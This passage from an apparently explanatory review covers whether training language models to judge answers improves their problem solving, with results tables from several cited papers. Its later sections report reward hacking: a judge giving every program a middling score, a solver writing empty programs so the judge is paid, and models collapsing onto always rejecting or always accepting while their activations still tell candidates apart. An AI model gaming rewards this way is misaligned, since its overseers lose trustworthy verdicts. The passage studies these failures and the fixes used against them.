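The theorem is compatible with Chen and colleagues' results because it shows only that solving need not improve. Their experiment also differed from the Pythia experiment in ways that favour transfer. Their models trained only on problems that they could sometimes solve, whereas Pythia could not solve any of its problems. Their models also reasoned before each verdict, which gave them a chance to practise solving.

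A verdict reward may in fact be an indirect reward for solving. Suppose a model judges by solving and comparing, with q again the chance that it repeats the candidate's mistake. A right answer of its own then always earns the reward. With equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates, a wrong one earns it with probability

½(1 − q).

This is 40% when q is 0.2 but only 10% when q is 0.8, as it might be for a model judging its own solutions. At 10%, reasoning that leads to right answers would be rewarded ten times as often as reasoning that leads to wrong ones, so training would reinforce much the same reasoning as a direct reward for solving would. Rewarding one-word verdicts, which leave no room to solve the problem, would test this explanation.

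Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the judging copies had learned to notice mistakes when solving problems. They took the 7B model's reasoning on 1,545 problems, had GPT-4.1 insert errors into the opening steps, and asked models to continue from there. The judging copy reached the right answer more often than the solving copy or the untrained model. It may have caught the errors, or it may have ignored the opening and started again.

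Extra exposure to the problems is a weaker explanation for the gain, because both copies drew on the same problems and the test used different ones, so memorised answers would not help. Some of the gain could still come from reinforcement learning in general. *JudgeRLVR* (Duo, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which models improved even with spurious rewards. Testing a copy rewarded for random verdicts would show how much of the gain depends on judging well.

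#### A larger model

Duo and colleagues ran a similar experiment on Qwen3-30B-A3B and did report how well the model solved problems beforehand. They first trained it on examples of worked reasoning, then used reinforcement learning on mathematics problems with equal numbers of correct and incorrect candidates.

| Reinforcement learning | Mathematics | Other tasks | Tokens per mathematics problem |
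|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.0% | 74.5% | 22,600 |
| Judging only | 75.9% | 77.8% | 22,400 |
| Solving only | 76.1% | 73.7% | 23,400 |
| Judging, then solving | 79.8% | 78.1% | 14,800 |
| Both mixed, then solving | 79.7% | 75.0% | 16,400 |

Training only on judging raised the mathematics average by 1.9 points, nearly as much as training only on solving. Training on judging and then on solving raised it by 5.8 points in the same total number of steps as training only on solving. These results are better evidence of transfer than Chen and colleagues' main comparison, although they come from a single model and the gain from judging alone is small.

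Other results from the same model suggest that something besides mathematical judgement changed. Training it to judge mathematics raised its score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions about format, from 80.6% to 85.9%. Its writing style also became steadily less like the original model's during this training, while training on solving left the style almost unchanged. Duo and colleagues interpret this as a more efficient style of reasoning that carries over to solving. But the model's answers became much shorter only after it had also trained on solving, whereas in the smaller models judging practice alone seemed to shorten them.

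#### A case without transfer

A model that gets better at judging answers does not always get better at solving problems. *Euston* (Cheng, Dai and Sun, 2026) trained a reasoning model with 8 billion parameters on 6,052 mathematical statements from research papers, half of which had been altered to make them false. The model was rewarded only for correctly answering "True" or "False".

Accuracy among readable verdicts rose from 47.6% to 63.9%. The model's score on the AIME 2026 competition fell from 69.2% to 65.0%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An earlier run with less data also raised verdict accuracy, to 60.1%, but its AIME score fell to 40.0%.

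The lack of transfer fits the idea that verdict rewards work by indirectly rewarding solving. A statement such as a theorem has no final answer to calculate and compare, so judging it gives the model less practice at problems like those in AIME.

### Training one model in both roles

Two papers had already trained models both to solve problems and to judge answers. *Incentivizing LLMs to Self-Verify Their Answers* (2025) combined the two tasks in a single training process, and Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, but Verify*, reported that joint training improved both skills. Chen and colleagues compared the first paper's mixed method with two that train the skills separately. One trains the model to judge for 400 steps and then to solve for 600, while the other alternates between judging and solving throughout.

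| Model | Solving only | Judging only | Mixed | Judging, then solving | Alternating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 21.1% | 21.6% | 22.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 28.5% | 29.1% | 29.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 37.2% | 38.7% | 40.3% |

Alternating beat solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points. Judging followed by solving did no better than judging alone, unlike in Duo and colleagues' experiment. Differences of a point or so mean little here, because the two AIME tests have only 30 problems each but make up a third of the average.

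Singh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *V1*, found larger gains on programming. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct both to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs, scoring each one. For each training problem, this jointly trained model wrote four programs and made four comparisons, while a model trained only to solve wrote eight programs. The jointly trained model had less practice at solving, but its first attempts were right more often, by 2.9 and 2.7 points on two versions of LiveCodeBench and by 8.7 points on CodeContests. A version that scored programs one at a time, which is closer to giving verdicts, did about 6 points worse on CodeContests than the one that compared pairs.

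Singh and colleagues also had to fix two problems with joint training. The judge learned to give every program a middling score, because that earned half the reward whether the program was right or wrong. They stopped this by rewarding only scores close to the correct end of the scale. The solver could also start writing empty programs, which were so easy to judge that the judge got its full reward. To prevent this, they trained the judge only on pairs with at least one correct program.

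### When a reward teaches one verdict

If most candidate answers are wrong, a model can earn a high reward by always rejecting. This happened in a trial run for *Beyond the Verdict*, where 85% of the training programs were incorrect and the reward depended only on the verdict. The reward rose during training, but verdict accuracy on separate programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The model also largely stopped running tests, and its tool use fell from 4.9 times per program to less than once. The researchers then gave a correct rejection only 5% of the full reward unless the model also supplied evidence of the bug.

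*Critique to Verify* (2025) reported the same problem when about 75% of candidates were incorrect, and solved it by using equal numbers of correct and incorrect ones.

Balanced data is not enough if one verdict is easier to get paid for. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, trained models on equal numbers of correct and buggy programs. The answer "correct" always earned a fixed payment b, even for a buggy program, because tests can reveal a bug but cannot prove that there is none. The answer "buggy" earned r, but only if the model supplied an input that made the program fail. If the model finds such an input with probability p, reporting a bug in a buggy program pays better on average when

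p × r > b.

Before this training, one of the models found a working input 73.5% of the time. If r is 1 and b is 0.8, it would earn more by calling every program correct. Across experiments on code, logic puzzles and school mathematics, no run with pr above b collapsed onto the unchecked answer. Some runs with pr slightly below b also avoided this collapse, because the models became better at earning the checked reward during training.

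Rewarding the models too heavily for finding bugs caused the opposite error, rejecting correct programs. When pr was three times b, the two code models accepted only 45% and 52% of correct programs. When pr was twice b, they accepted about as many as before training.

A model that always gives the same verdict may still be able to tell the candidates apart. For the logic puzzles, which ask whether a conclusion follows from given facts and rules, Bottman and Oblomkov fitted a simple classifier to a model's internal activations before training. After training led the model to call nearly every conclusion valid, the same classifier still ranked valid conclusions above invalid ones, with an AUROC of 0.92 to 0.99. Most invalid conclusions now scored above the classifier's original threshold for validity, so training had shifted the threshold for acceptance while the model's activations still distinguished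 valid conclusions from invalid ones.

The published figures in *Euston* imply that wrongful rejections fell after training, from about 65% to 52% of the readable verdicts on true statements. As a share of all true statements, they rose from 38.5% to 51.5%, which resembles the other cases of a model learning to reject. But the share before training was low partly because the untrained model often ran out of space before giving a verdict. The figures imply that it gave one for only 59.5% of the true statements.

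The opposite collapse can occur when a model's own verdicts supply its reward and no reference answer corrects them. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) calls this "always-yes collapse". The same weights produce both the answers and the verdicts, so training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient, and the reward alone does not favor better answers.
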